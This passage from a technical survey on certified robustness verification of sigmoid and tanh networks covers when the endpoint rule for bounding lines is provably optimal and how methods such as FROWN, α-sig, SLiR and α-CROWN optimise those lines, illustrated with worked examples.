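The condition on touching points gives a simple test of whether a set of lines is the best possible. The lines are optimal if, at the worst input for those lines, every line touches its envelope at the value its neuron receives. The certified bound then equals G at that input, and no choice of lines can certify more than the minimum of G.

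This test suggests an iterative method. The verifier could start with any lines, find their worst input, redraw each line so that it touches its envelope at the value the neuron receives from that input, and repeat. In the example with margin 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), this works in one step. The worst input for the least-area lines is x₁ = x₂ = −1, and redrawing the lines there gives the best mixture.

The same method fails on the margin σ(z₁) − σ(z₂). The least-area lines certify a bound of −0.463, and the worst inputs include the corner x₁ = x₂ = −1. Redrawing the lines at that corner gives the first neuron the tangent at −2 and leaves the second neuron's line unchanged. The worst input then moves to x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, and the bound drops to −0.606. Redrawing the lines there moves the worst input back to x₁ = x₂ = −1 with the same bound, so the method alternates between the two corners without end.

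The best lines are the tangents at −1 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, which certify −0.462, the true minimum. The tangent points −1 and 1 come from the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1, the middle of an edge of the box. A linear bound always has a worst input at a corner, so a verifier that checks only corners never finds this point. Adjusting the slopes in small steps avoids the problem because they can converge to values that balance the two corners.

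### What changes with more layers

Salman and colleagues prove a version of the minimax result for networks of any depth, with the input intervals held fixed. They replace every activation function with its envelopes and show that the resulting convex problem has the same optimum as its dual problem. The dual's variables include a multiplier for each constraint, and for each neuron the ratio of two of these multipliers acts as the slope of a bounding line. The result requires the envelopes to have limited slope, which holds for the sigmoid because its slope never exceeds 0.25.

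If the relaxed earlier layers already keep every z inside its interval, the best lines again touch the envelopes at the values from the relaxed worst case. Otherwise, the interval limits exclude some values that the relaxed layers allow, and lines alone may not be able to use that restriction.

In a deeper layer, those values can lie outside the neuron's actual domain, as they did in the chain of single neurons under the third view.

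A neuron in an early layer can also have several values that matter. Keep the same z₁ and z₂, and let two second-layer neurons receive

w₁ = 4σ(z₁) − 2 and w₂ = 4σ(z₂) − 2,

with output σ(w₁) − σ(w₂). The smallest value of w₁ is −1.523, at z₁ = −2, so the first neuron's lower line should touch the curve at −2 when the verifier computes the interval of w₁. The smallest output is at x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1, where z₁ = −1. When the verifier bounds the output, the lower line of the same neuron should therefore touch at −1.

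With the best lines for each purpose, the verifier certifies an output of at least −0.432, which is the true minimum. Using least-area lines throughout gives −0.433, and using endpoint lines throughout gives −0.519. Least-area lines are therefore better than endpoint lines here, but they are worse for the margin 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), even though the first-layer neurons have the same input intervals in both cases.

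In this small network, using the tangents at −1 and 1 for both purposes would do no harm. They widen the intervals of w₁ and w₂ from ±1.523 to ±1.711, but the best second-layer lines are still valid on the wider intervals. In general, wider intervals can make the best lines for later layers invalid.

In deep networks, slopes are harder to choose well than intercepts. Lyu and colleagues prove, without assuming the self-consistency condition, that if all slopes are fixed, lowering the intercepts of upper lines and raising those of lower lines never worsens the bound. Changing an intercept only adds a constant to the final linear expression, so the worst input stays the same. But changing the slope of a neuron's line in a later layer changes the coefficients of every earlier neuron that feeds into it. If an earlier neuron's coefficient changes sign, the verifier switches between that neuron's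 lower and upper lines. The value at which the earlier neuron's line should be tight therefore depends on lines in later layers, which the verifier has not yet reached when it computes that neuron's interval.

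## Networks for which the endpoint rule is provably best

In one family of networks, a neuron's line should always be tight at an end of its interval when the verifier bounds an output, and the verifier knows which end in advance. Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues covers this family. It states that endpoint lines at every neuron give a network-wise tightest approximation if the weights meet two conditions:

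- In the first layer, the weights leaving any one input are all positive or all negative.
- In every later layer, no weight is negative.

Biases can have either sign, and one input may have positive weights while another has negative ones.

### One corner pushes every neuron to the same end

Let x_min be the corner of the input box where every input with positive weights takes its smallest allowed value and every input with negative weights takes its largest. Each first-layer neuron's input sum is smallest at x_min, and so is its output, because the S-shaped function is increasing. Second-layer neurons add up these outputs with non-negative weights, so their sums are also smallest at x_min. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, including the outputs. At the opposite corner, x_max, every neuron reaches the top of its true range.

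In a lower bound on any later sum, all the coefficients are non-negative, so the sign rule selects lower lines. Endpoint lines slope upward, so the linear expression is smallest at x_min. At x_min, the input to every first-layer neuron is exactly l, and its lower line equals σ(l). The verifier's lower limit for each second-layer sum is therefore the true minimum. By the same argument at x_max, the upper limit is the true maximum. Since the second-layer intervals are exact, the argument applies again to the third layer, and so on to the outputs.

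The certified range of each output is therefore its true range, which no choice of lines can improve. Zhang and colleagues reach their conclusion by contradiction instead. A tighter bound at the output would need a tighter interval somewhere in the layer before it, and so on back to the input box, but the input box is the same for every method.

The proof requires only that the lower line is exact at l, the upper line is exact at u, and neither slopes downward. The lines of DeepZ and DeepPoly also satisfy this, as do the horizontal lines σ(l) and σ(u). Using only horizontal lines amounts to interval bound propagation, which passes a single interval per neuron from layer to layer. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, note that non-negative weights make this method exact for linear networks. The corner argument extends the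 result to S-shaped functions.

The verifier can find the range of a score in such a network without any linear bounds, by running the network once on x_min and once on x_max. Theorem 2 shows that the area rule can lose precision here and the endpoint rule cannot, but it does not show that the endpoint rule is better than other rules that are exact at the ends.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the result also covers ReLU networks when the lower line is 0 and the upper line is the chord. On an interval that contains 0, the lower line equals the ReLU at the left end, and the chord equals it at both ends.

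### How far the conditions stretch

The condition on the first layer is necessary in general. A counterexample is the network with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, both inputs in [−1, 1], and output 7σ(z₁) + σ(z₂). Both output weights are positive, but x₂ has a positive weight into one neuron and a negative weight into the other. The true minimum is 1.334, at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where the second neuron's input is 0, the midpoint of its interval. Endpoint lines for both neurons certify a lower bound of 1.164. Switching only the second neuron to the least-area line raises the bound to 1.307.

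The theorem also holds for some networks with negative weights. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), reversing the sign of a hidden neuron's bias and of all the weights into and out of it changes the next layer's input only by a constant. The endpoint rule has the same symmetry, so the certified range does not change. The theorem therefore holds for any network that meets the two conditions after such reversals.

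Few networks trained without constraints will qualify. For linear networks with two layers of weights, Mao and colleagues prove that interval propagation is exact if and only if, for every input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden neurons have the same sign. When this condition holds and no weight is zero, a network with d inputs and d outputs has only 2d − 1 free signs among the d² in its overall weight matrix. For d = 100, that is 199 out of 10,000.

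The proof also needs the input region to contain a point where all inputs are at their extremes together, such as the corner of a box. A round region has no such point. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie in a disc of radius 1 around 0 and the output is σ(x₁) + σ(x₂). The weights meet both conditions, but x₁ and x₂ cannot both be −1. The endpoint lines give a certified lower bound of 0.653, whereas the tangents at −0.707 give 0.660, the true minimum. The theorem therefore holds only for ℓ∞.

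### Where non-negative networks are useful

Non-negative weights suit problems in which an attacker can add to an input but cannot easily remove anything from it. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, study malware detection, where an attacker can hide a malicious program by adding harmless content to unused parts of the file. If the features and weights are non-negative, added content cannot lower the malware score. In the proof, the original file is x_min. They report that this constraint cut successful evasion to almost 0% for malware and to 0% for spam.

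A malware classifier with non-negative weights can't use features typical of harmless files as evidence that a file is harmless, so its accuracy is likely to drop. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) reports that a classifier trained this way wrongly flagged 0.75% of harmless files and missed 6.29% of malicious ones.

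Hardware can also impose the constraint. *Non-negative isomorphic neural networks for photonic neuromorphic accelerators* (Kirtas, Passalis and colleagues, 2023) discusses chips that compute with light. Many such designs add up optical power, which cannot be negative.

The restriction to non-negative weights is severe for general use. Piotrowski, Cavalcante and Gabor show in *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks* that networks with non-negative weights and biases are monotonic, so raising an input can never lower an output. An output of such a network cannot be highest for a mid-grey pixel and lower for both black and white. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2023) prove in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* that networks with non-decreasing activation functions and no negative weights are not universal approximators, so there are some functions they cannot approximate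 however large they are.

### How much the endpoint rule gains

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on networks they trained with only non-negative weights, using the same three kinds of image as the DualApp experiments. The networks correctly classified about 90% of handwritten digits, 85% of clothing images and 40% of colour photographs. They compared NeWise, which uses the endpoint rule, with VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier. For each network, they averaged the certified radius over the correctly classified images among the first 100 in the test set. This leaves only about 40 colour photographs per network.

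NeWise certified the largest average radius on all 22 sigmoid networks in the main comparison. It did the same on all the additional networks in the appendix: 5 sigmoid, 30 tanh and 32 arctan. The table summarises its gains.

| Compared with | Median gain, 22 sigmoid networks | Largest gain, 22 sigmoid networks | Median gain, 30 tanh networks | Largest gain, 30 tanh networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
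| VeriNet | 15% | 61% | 18% | 146% |
| DeepCert | 15% | 65% | 21% | 173% |
| RobustVerifier | 19% | 96% | 27% | 208% |

The largest sigmoid gain was 96.22%, on a four-layer network for clothing images with 100 neurons per layer, where the average radius rose from 0.0159 with RobustVerifier to 0.0312. Gains were much lower on small convolutional networks for colour photographs, at about 3% for sigmoid and 1% to 2% for tanh. The four tools had similar running times.

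The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, an improvement of up to 251.28% in certified radius. This is the gain over DeepCert in the standard deviation of the radius, on a tanh network with three layers of 700 neurons for handwritten digits. The average radius on that network rose by 170.99%, from 0.0016 to 0.0044. The largest gain in average radius on any network was 207.77%.

The average radius is a better measure of a verifier's strength than the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues treat a larger standard deviation as a merit because it shows the method is more sensitive to differences between images. But the standard deviation also grows when every radius grows by the same factor, and it doesn't measure how much a verifier can prove for a typical image.

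The gains tended to increase with depth. On fully connected sigmoid networks for colour photographs, NeWise's average radius was larger than VeriNet's by 15%, 19%, 26% and 47% for networks with 4, 5, 6 and 9 layers of 100 neurons. Convolutional networks for digits showed a similar pattern. The increase with depth agrees with the result for the chain of single neurons under the second view. On networks with weights of both signs, the endpoint rule is not always best.

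### The margin has weights of both signs

Theorem 2 concerns the range of each score, but robustness depends on the margin, where the rival's weights are subtracted. The second condition can therefore fail for the margin even when the network has no negative weights.

Zhang and colleagues' example for the theorem does not show this problem. They take the two-neuron network with margin 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), replace its three negative weights with 1, 5 and 1, and obtain the output range [1.430, 10.570], which is exactly 12 times the sigmoid's range on [−2, 2]. With every weight positive, the extra output neuron adds the two scores instead of subtracting one from the other, so its output is no longer a margin.

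A small network shows what happens to a real margin. Let both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and let the scores be

- 7σ(x₁ + x₂) for the correct class
- σ(x₁) for the rival.

The second input has zero weight into the rival's neuron, but the corner argument still holds, so the theorem applies. The correct class's score is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where it is 0.834, and the rival's score is largest at x₁ = 1, where it is 0.731. Endpoint lines give both numbers exactly, so the separate test proves a margin of 0.834 − 0.731 = 0.103. The true minimum margin is larger, 0.565 at x₁ = x₂ = −1, because x₁ cannot be −1 and 1 at once.

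If the verifier bounds the margin as a single expression with the same endpoint lines, it gets

margin ≥ 1.7699 + 0.5383x₁ + 0.7350x₂,

which is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where it is 0.497. The remaining loss comes entirely from the rival's neuron. Its upper line is the tangent at 1, which has height 0.338 at −1, while the sigmoid is only 0.269 there. The steepest supporting line, 0.2357z + 0.5046, passes through the left end of the curve. With this upper line, the certified bound is 0.565, the true minimum.

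| Lines | How the verifier uses them | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| endpoint rule | each score separately | 0.103 |
| horizontal lines σ(l) and σ(u) | margin as one expression | 0.103 |
| area rule | margin as one expression | 0.183 |
| endpoint rule | margin as one expression | 0.497 |
| endpoint lower line, upper line exact at the left end | margin as one expression | 0.565 |

The property behind Theorem 2 causes the loss. At x_min, every neuron is at the left end of its interval, including the neurons that feed the rival's score. For the margin, their upper lines should therefore be exact at l, but the endpoint rule makes them exact at u. Moving the exact point to l would not work for every margin, because if the class with weight 7 were the rival, the worst input would be x_max and the upper line would need to be exact at u.

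The certified radius shrinks as well. Around the input x₁ = x₂ = 0, the classification cannot change within a radius of 2.05. The separate test certifies a radius of only 1.06 using the exact range of each score, while the endpoint rule certifies 1.45 when the margin is treated as one expression.

Mao and colleagues prove that a continuous classifier is robust, with a unique winning class, exactly when the true maximum of each rival's score minus the correct class's score is negative. The bounds that matter are therefore those on these score differences. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) reports that merging the last layer with the property to be proved slightly improves interval bounds. In the example above, merging does not improve the bounds from horizontal lines because the two scores share no hidden neuron.

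The condition on the last layer also barely restricts how a network classifies. A designer can make any last layer non-negative by adding a large enough multiple of each hidden neuron's output to every score, and this leaves the margins unchanged because every score shifts by the same amount. Fleshman and colleagues cite a related proof by Chorowski and Zurada for networks that end in a softmax, whose probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and conclude that non-negative weights offer little protection in such networks.

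In the example, subtracting σ(x₁) from both scores gives 7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁) and 0. The network makes the same decisions, but it no longer meets the theorem's conditions. Even so, the separate test with endpoint lines certifies 0.497 instead of 0.103, because the first score is now the margin.

The strength of the evidence from the non-negative networks therefore depends on which test the tools used. If the tools bounded each score separately, as in the test for Theorem 1, no lines could have certified a larger radius than NeWise's, and horizontal lines would have certified the same radius. If they bounded the margin directly, the theorem does not guarantee NeWise's better results, so those results would be an empirical finding about these networks.

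The theorem applies in full when a network compares a single score with a fixed threshold, as the malware detectors do, because there is no other score to subtract. With several classes, it still gives the exact input interval of every hidden neuron from two runs of the network, so the verifier can choose its lines solely to tighten the bound on the margin.

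## How bounding lines are optimised for the output

Few trained networks have weights for which a fixed rule is provably best. On the others, a verifier can search for good lines and use the certified bound itself to judge them. Most tools that do this run the same loop:

1. Draw starting lines for every neuron, usually by a fixed rule.
2. Run backsubstitution to get the certified bound.
3. Compute the gradient of the bound, which is the rate at which it changes with each line's slope or touching point.
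4. Move every slope or touching point a small step in the direction that raises the bound.
5. Replace any line that has become invalid with the nearest valid one, and return to step 2.

Every round uses valid lines and therefore produces a sound bound, so the verifier can stop whenever it runs out of time. If it keeps the best bound so far, extra rounds never make the result worse.

### What a gradient step does to a line

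In backsubstitution, each neuron's output has a coefficient c. Let h be the line that the sign rule selects for the neuron, and let z* be the neuron's input in the worst case. In a deeper layer, z* depends on the lines of the earlier layers. The neuron adds c·h(z*) to the certified bound. If h touches the sigmoid at d, then

h(z*) = σ(d) + σ′(d)(z* − d),

and as d moves, the neuron's contribution changes at the rate

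c · σ″(d) · (z* − d).

A neuron uses its lower line if its coefficient c is positive and its upper line if c is negative. The lower line touches the convex part of the curve, where σ″ is positive, and the upper line touches the concave part, where σ″ is negative. So c·σ″(d) is positive in both cases, and a small step that raises the bound moves the touching point d towards z*. For one hidden layer, this agrees with the earlier result that each of the best lines touches its envelope at the worst-case value.

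For the same margin, 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), the optimisation starts from the least-area lines with a step length of 1. The worst input gives z₁ = −2 and z₂ = 0. The first neuron's rate is −0.663, so its touching point moves from −0.917 to −1.580. The second neuron's rate is −0.080, which would move its touching point from 0.917 to 0.837. The tangent at 0.837 is below the curve at −2, so step 5 returns the point to 0.917.

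| Round | First neuron's lower line touches at | Second neuron's upper line touches at | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | −0.917 | 0.917 | −0.075 |
| 1 | −1.580 | 0.917 | 0.252 |
| 2 | −1.854 | 0.917 | 0.301 |
| 3 | −1.941 | 0.917 | 0.306 |

One round is enough to prove robustness, and three rounds come within 0.001 of the best possible bound, 0.307.

A step can also make the bound worse. For the margin σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), two corners of the input box tie for the worst input. Starting from the least-area lines, a step of length 1 computed at x₁ = x₂ = −1 lowers the bound from −0.463 to −0.471, because the other corner becomes the worst input. The bound has a kink wherever the worst corner changes or a coefficient changes sign. Near a kink, the search needs to take shorter steps and keep its best result.

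The loop improves only the quantity used as its objective. Lyu and colleagues state the robustness test for each score separately. As shown earlier, this test can fail where a bound on the margin succeeds.

### Searching over touching points

FROWN, which Lyu and colleagues built on CROWN, describes each line by the point d where it touches the sigmoid, so the line has slope σ′(d) and intercept σ(d) − σ′(d)·d. FROWN keeps d within the range of the supporting lines, so every line it tries is valid. On [−2, 2], that range is 0.917 to 2 for the upper line and −2 to −0.917 for the lower line. Step 5 of the loop then clips d to its range, which makes the method projected gradient descent. Where only the chord is possible, FROWN uses it and has nothing to optimise.

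FROWN goes through the network layer by layer and runs a separate search for each end of every neuron's input interval. Each search adjusts the bounding lines of all earlier layers, so FROWN tightens the intervals as well as the final bound. A layer of 2,048 neurons would need 4,096 searches, so on networks that wide Lyu and colleagues use a faster mode that optimises neurons in groups.

The FROWN paper restricts the search to supporting lines for simplicity, and remarks that a larger search space should give even tighter bounds. This can be true only when the worst case falls outside a neuron's proved interval, because for any valid line, some supporting line is at least as good throughout the interval. The worst case can fall outside because FROWN is not self-consistent, and a looser line then sometimes gives the better bound, as in the chain of single neurons.

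Algorithm 1 of Zhang and colleagues applies the same idea to networks with one hidden layer, where the input intervals are exact and don't depend on any lines. For each neuron, it draws the chord and checks whether it is a valid upper or lower line. If so, it fixes that line and optimises the other one. If not, it computes the two limiting tangents, which pass through the ends of the curve, and optimises both lines. It picks the starting touching points at random rather than by a rule, which is safe with one hidden layer because a local maximum there is also a global one.

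The algorithm then runs a preset number of rounds. In each, it computes the linear lower bound on the chosen output, finds its minimum G over the input box, and moves the touching points along the gradient of G. It accepts new lines only if they improve the result.

Two details in the printed pseudocode need correcting. The update uses the negative gradient, although the aim is to increase G. The more serious error is that when the chord is one of the lines, the algorithm lets the other line touch the curve anywhere in [l, u], which is safe only if the interval lies on one side of the inflection point. On [−3, 0.5], for example, the chord is the upper line, and the algorithm would allow the tangent at 0.5 as the lower line. At z = 0 this tangent is 0.505 and the sigmoid is 0.5, so the tangent isn't a lower bound. The lower line must touch the curve no further right than about −0.25, as FROWN's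 table of ranges specifies.

### Searching over slopes

The rate for a touching point contains the factor σ″(d), which is tiny in the flat parts of the sigmoid. At d = 6 it is about 0.0025 in size, compared with 0.087 at d = 0.917, so a search that starts from endpoint lines on a wide interval moves very slowly at first. Describing the line by its slope α removes this factor. For a tangent at d, the intercept is β = σ(d) − αd, and a small change in α changes β at the rate −d. The neuron's contribution to the bound then changes at the rate

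c · (z* − d).

To use slopes, the verifier needs the intercept as a function of the slope alone. Chevalier and colleagues derive one for the sigmoid in a method they call α-sig. The slope of the sigmoid at d can be written as

σ′(d) = 1 / (2 cosh d + 2).

Setting this equal to α and solving for d gives two touching points with the same slope,

d = ± cosh⁻¹(1/(2α) − 1),

one in the concave part for the upper line and one in the convex part for the lower line. With D for the positive solution, the intercepts are

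β_U = 1/(1 + e^(−D)) − αD and β_L = 1/(1 + e^D) + αD.

For α = 0.15, the expression in brackets is 2.333 and D is 1.491. The sigmoid at D is 0.816, so the upper line's intercept is 0.816 − 0.15 × 1.491 = 0.593. This is the line found earlier by comparing four values. The lower line with this slope has intercept 0.407, because the sigmoid's symmetry means the two intercepts always add up to 1.

Chevalier and colleagues leave other S-shaped functions to future work. Extending the method to tanh is simple because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. A tangent to tanh with slope m has intercept 2β − 1, where β is the intercept of the corresponding sigmoid tangent, which has slope m/4.

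#### Limits on the slope

The formula guarantees that the line touches the sigmoid somewhere, but not that the line is a valid bound on [l, u]. α-sig therefore clips every slope to a range that it computes before the search starts. The smallest slope is σ′(u) for the upper line and σ′(l) for the lower line. The largest is the slope of the tangent that passes through the curve's opposite endpoint, which is at l for the upper line and at u for the lower line. On [−2, 2], the range is 0.105 to 0.204 for both lines.

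That largest slope has no closed formula. Chevalier and colleagues replace the sigmoid near a trial point with a parabola, solve a quadratic equation for the line through the curve's endpoint that is tangent to the parabola, and use the tangent point as the next trial point. They report faster convergence than Newton's method with a similar amount of computation. On [−2, 2], starting from 2, the trial points are 0.731, 0.930 and 0.917. Unlike VeriNet's iteration, this one can overshoot the exact answer. The sigmoid's tangent at 0.731 has height 0.076 at −2, below the sigmoid's 0.119, so a program that stopped there would allow invalid upper bounds.

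Some intervals allow only the chord, and the paper's printed test for this case contains a mistake. With Δ = u − l, it reads

u − σ′(u)Δ ≤ l,

which would require σ′(u) ≥ 1. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so the condition can never hold. Both sides should contain heights on the curve:

σ(u) − σ′(u)Δ ≤ σ(l) for the upper line,

σ(l) + σ′(l)Δ ≥ σ(u) for the lower line.

These are the extended-tangent tests described earlier, and FROWN's table uses the same cases.

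The difference affects soundness. The sigmoid is convex on [−3, −1], so the upper line must be the chord. The corrected test detects this because the tangent at −1 has the value 0.269 − 0.197 × 2 = −0.124 at z = −3, which is below σ(−3) = 0.047. The printed test doesn't, and would allow the slope σ′(−1) = 0.197. The intercept formula then gives the line 0.197z + 0.534, which is not an upper bound because it equals −0.055 at z = −3, also below σ(−3).

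The formula is for tangents, so it gives the wrong intercept for a chord even when the slope is right. The chord on [−3, −1] has slope 0.111 and intercept 0.380, but the formula gives an intercept of 0.659 at that slope. The resulting line is still a valid bound, but it lies 0.28 above the chord everywhere. The printed algorithm applies the formula to every neuron, so a correct implementation must compute the intercepts of chords separately.

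#### Switching between upper and lower lines

As the search changes slopes in later layers, the coefficients of earlier neurons change too, and some change sign. In the earlier example with output σ(w₁) − σ(w₂), a first-layer neuron's coefficient is the slope of the lower line for w₁, which is 0.111, minus the slope of the upper line for w₂. The slope for w₂ can be anything from 0.045 to 0.197, so the coefficient falls from 0.066 to −0.086 as that slope rises. Once the slope passes 0.111, the coefficient is negative and the verifier must use that neuron's upper line instead of its lower line.

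In every round, α-sig therefore runs a backward pass that records the sign of each coefficient. The signs determine whether the intercept formula uses β_U or β_L. α-sig then clips each slope to the range for the line it currently describes. When a coefficient changes sign, it passes through zero, where the choice of line doesn't affect the bound, so the bound is continuous but has a kink there.

The search adjusts only the slopes, because each slope determines its intercept. Chevalier and colleagues also tried treating slope and intercept as separate unknowns and moving each pair back to a valid combination after every step, but this worked less well. They update the slopes with Adam, which rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, and ran 300 steps in their tests. They acknowledge that the problem is non-convex in deep networks, and say only that the search converges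 to what appears to be a global maximum.

### Shifting a line until it is valid

α-sig and FROWN must clip their parameters to keep the lines valid. SLiR, the tool by Kern and colleagues, needs no clipping for validity. It takes any slope m and shifts the line up or down until it just touches the curve. As in the earlier construction of supporting lines, the upper line's intercept is the maximum of σ(x) − mx on [l, u], and the lower line's is the minimum. Every slope gives a valid line, so an error in the slope range could loosen the bound but not make it false.

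Besides the ends of the interval, SLiR has to check only the critical points, where the curve has slope m. For the sigmoid, they follow from σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Solving s(1 − s) = m gives

s = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m), and x = −ln(1/s − 1).

For m = 0.15 this gives x = ±1.491, as in the α-sig formula. For tanh, the slope is 1 − tanh², so the critical points are x = ±artanh √(1 − m). The paper mistakenly prints arctan instead of artanh. At m = 0.5, the correct positive point is 0.881, with an intercept of 0.266. The arctan formula gives 0.615, with an intercept of 0.240, so the line would cross the curve on [−1, 2].

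Unlike α-sig's formula, the shifting rule also handles the chord. With slope 0.111 on [−3, −1], the values of σ(x) − mx are 0.380 at both ends and 0.341 at the only critical point inside the interval, −1.93. The maximum, 0.380, is the chord's intercept.

Kern and colleagues still restrict the slopes to the envelope's range, which they compute from the convex hull of sampled points on the curve. When the search could choose slopes freely on a test network with a different activation function, the bound deteriorated sharply after the first step. Clamping the slopes to the range reduced the problem, but the search remained sensitive to the step length because the ranges can be narrow and their widths vary considerably between neurons. For a sigmoid on [−2, 2], the range is only 0.099 wide, so changing the slope by 0.1 would move it from one end of the range to the other.

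Their solution is to give each line a parameter θ that can take any value, and to set

slope = a_min + (a_max − a_min) · σ(θ).

Here the sigmoid only maps θ to a fraction between 0 and 1, so the same step in θ covers a similar share of every neuron's range. To start from a given slope α, the program must set θ = ln((α − a_min)/(a_max − α)), the inverse of this formula. The printed version has a_max − a_min in the denominator, so a search meant to start in the middle of the range would start a third of the way up. Near both ends of the range, the slope barely changes with θ, and the least-area line on [−2, 2] starts at one of these ends. Kern and colleagues keep the starting fraction slightly away from 0 and 1, and an optimiser that rescales its steps reduces the effect further.

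SLiR finds its starting slopes by minimising the area between the two lines, also by gradient descent. It then minimises an upper bound on the violation of the required property, which is equivalent to maximising a lower bound on the margin. With several properties, it minimises the sum of these upper bounds. The sum does no harm if each property has its own slopes, but it would favour some properties over others if they shared one set. For the outputs y₁ and y₂ of the fourth view, the steepest of the three lines maximises the sum of the two lower bounds, but it gives y₁ a lower bound of 0.065 instead of the possible 0.119.

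Many activation functions have no formula for their critical points. For these, SLiR computes the shifts from two piecewise linear curves, one above the function and one below it. It builds the curves once, before the search begins, and needs only a bound on the function's slope to do so. Sigmoid and tanh don't require this step. The main benefit is generality. Kern and colleagues count 154 lines of code for their relaxations, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN for the activation functions that both support.

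### Tuning two numbers for the whole network

*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* uses a gradient-free search that describes the upper lines of an entire network by a starting point s and a multiplier ψ. For each neuron, it tries the tangent at s and, if that tangent is invalid, multiplies the touching point by ψ until the tangent is valid. Lower lines work the same way on the negative side. The paper also gives negative ranges for their multipliers, but a negative multiplier would move the touching point to the wrong side of zero, so the ranges must refer to absolute values.

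With s = 0.5 and ψ = 1.5, the upper lines are as follows.

| Input interval | Points tried | Line touches at | Steepest supporting line touches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.5, 0.75, 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.92 |
| [−4, 4] | 0.5, 0.75, 1.125, 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.54 |
| [1, 3] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

On [1, 3], the tangent at 0.5 is a valid upper bound but touches the curve outside the interval, and the tangent at 1 is lower throughout the interval. The validity check as printed doesn't rule out such lines.

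SMAC, a general-purpose tuning program, chooses s and ψ. It runs the verifier with one pair of values, records the certified bound, and fits a statistical model (a random forest) that predicts the bound for pairs it hasn't tried. It then tries the pair with the most promising prediction and updates the model. The experiments used 150 trials for each image, with s between 0.01 and 2 and ψ between 1.01 and 3. Kinks in the bound don't disturb the search because it never computes a gradient.

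A shared search is limited because all neurons use the same parameters. For the output 7σ(z₁) + σ(z₂), with both inputs in [−2, 2], the best lower line touches the sigmoid at −2 for the first neuron and at −0.917 for the second. These lines certify a lower bound of 1.307. A shared search must give both neurons the same touching point because their intervals are identical. The best shared point is −1.75, which certifies 1.184, little better than the 1.164 from the endpoint rule.

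### α-CROWN and the intervals of earlier layers

α-CROWN is the optimiser in α,β-CROWN and the usual standard of comparison. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, worked it out for ReLU networks. The ReLU's lower line αz is valid for every α between 0 and 1, whatever the ends of the interval, so clipping α to that range after each gradient step keeps the bound sound. For an S-shaped function, the valid slopes depend on l and u, so the limits differ from neuron to neuron and change whenever an interval does.

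Xu and colleagues state that their method extends to other activation functions, but they derive it only for the ReLU. In 2024, the tool optimised lines for sigmoid networks but not for tanh networks. By 2026, Kern and colleagues could run α-CROWN on both a sigmoid and a tanh network, and on each it proved more images robust after optimisation than before.

α-CROWN is also designed to tighten the intervals of earlier layers. Backsubstitution computes these intervals too, so the search can tighten a neuron's interval by adjusting the slopes in the layers before it. Xu and colleagues regard this as the main advantage over a linear programming solver. With the intervals held fixed, the best slopes can only match the solver's result, but the search can do better if it also tightens the intervals.

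In the chain of single neurons, least-area lines on the first neuron give the second an input interval of ±2.18 instead of the true ±1.90. Suppose the proof needs the second neuron's upper line to be as low as possible at −1.90. On the true interval, the best line equals the sigmoid there, at 0.130. On the wider interval, no search can find a valid line lower than 0.157 there.

α-CROWN appears to optimise these intervals for S-shaped networks, judging by its running times. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons, Kern and colleagues measured 16 seconds for the starting bounds on 100 images and 3,185 seconds after 20 optimisation steps for the lower bounds and 20 for the upper bounds. Each step therefore took about as long as computing the starting bounds five times. With fixed intervals, a step would have needed only a few backsubstitutions from the output, instead of thousands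 from the hidden neurons.

SLiR runs in the same software framework, and its intervals can also tighten at each step, so it recomputes the range of allowed slopes every time. α-sig takes its intervals as given. In the tests, they came from interval bound propagation, which is usually much looser than backsubstitution. Chevalier and colleagues chose it to show what their lines could achieve with loose intervals, and they concede that the result depends on good intervals. If a neuron's input is unbounded, α-sig's lines become the constants 0 and 1.

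*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends α,β-CROWN to split a sigmoid or tanh neuron's interval in two and verify each part separately. For each part, the verifier updates the neuron's interval and computes a new certified bound.

### Was α-sig the first optimisable relaxation of the sigmoid?

FROWN optimised bounding lines for sigmoid and tanh by gradient in 2019, and for a crossing interval it searches the same supporting lines as α-sig. Its formulas for slope and intercept are as explicit as α-sig's, and simpler, because they start from the touching point and need no inverse function. Algorithm 1 of Zhang and colleagues also optimised the lines by gradient in 2022, for networks with one hidden layer. This earlier work contradicts the statement by Chevalier and colleagues that no "explicitly optimizable, maximally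 tight linear relaxation strategy for sigmoid activation functions" existed before theirs.

α-CROWN also optimised sigmoid lines by the time Chevalier and colleagues compared it with α-sig. Their own plots show its bounds on sigmoid networks before and after optimisation.

A narrower version of the claim is still true when α-sig is compared with these three methods. α-sig computes the intercept of a sigmoid's tangent in closed form from the slope alone, so the search can work with slopes directly and switch a neuron between its upper and lower lines by changing a sign. This may make the search faster, but it doesn't provide any better lines than FROWN could already reach.

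## Fixed rules and optimised lines compared on trained networks

A fixed rule gives a verifier one line per bound with almost no computation, while optimisation lets it use any supporting line. Only measurements on trained networks can show how much the wider choice helps and how much the fixed rules differ from one another.

### VeriNet and DeepCert almost tie

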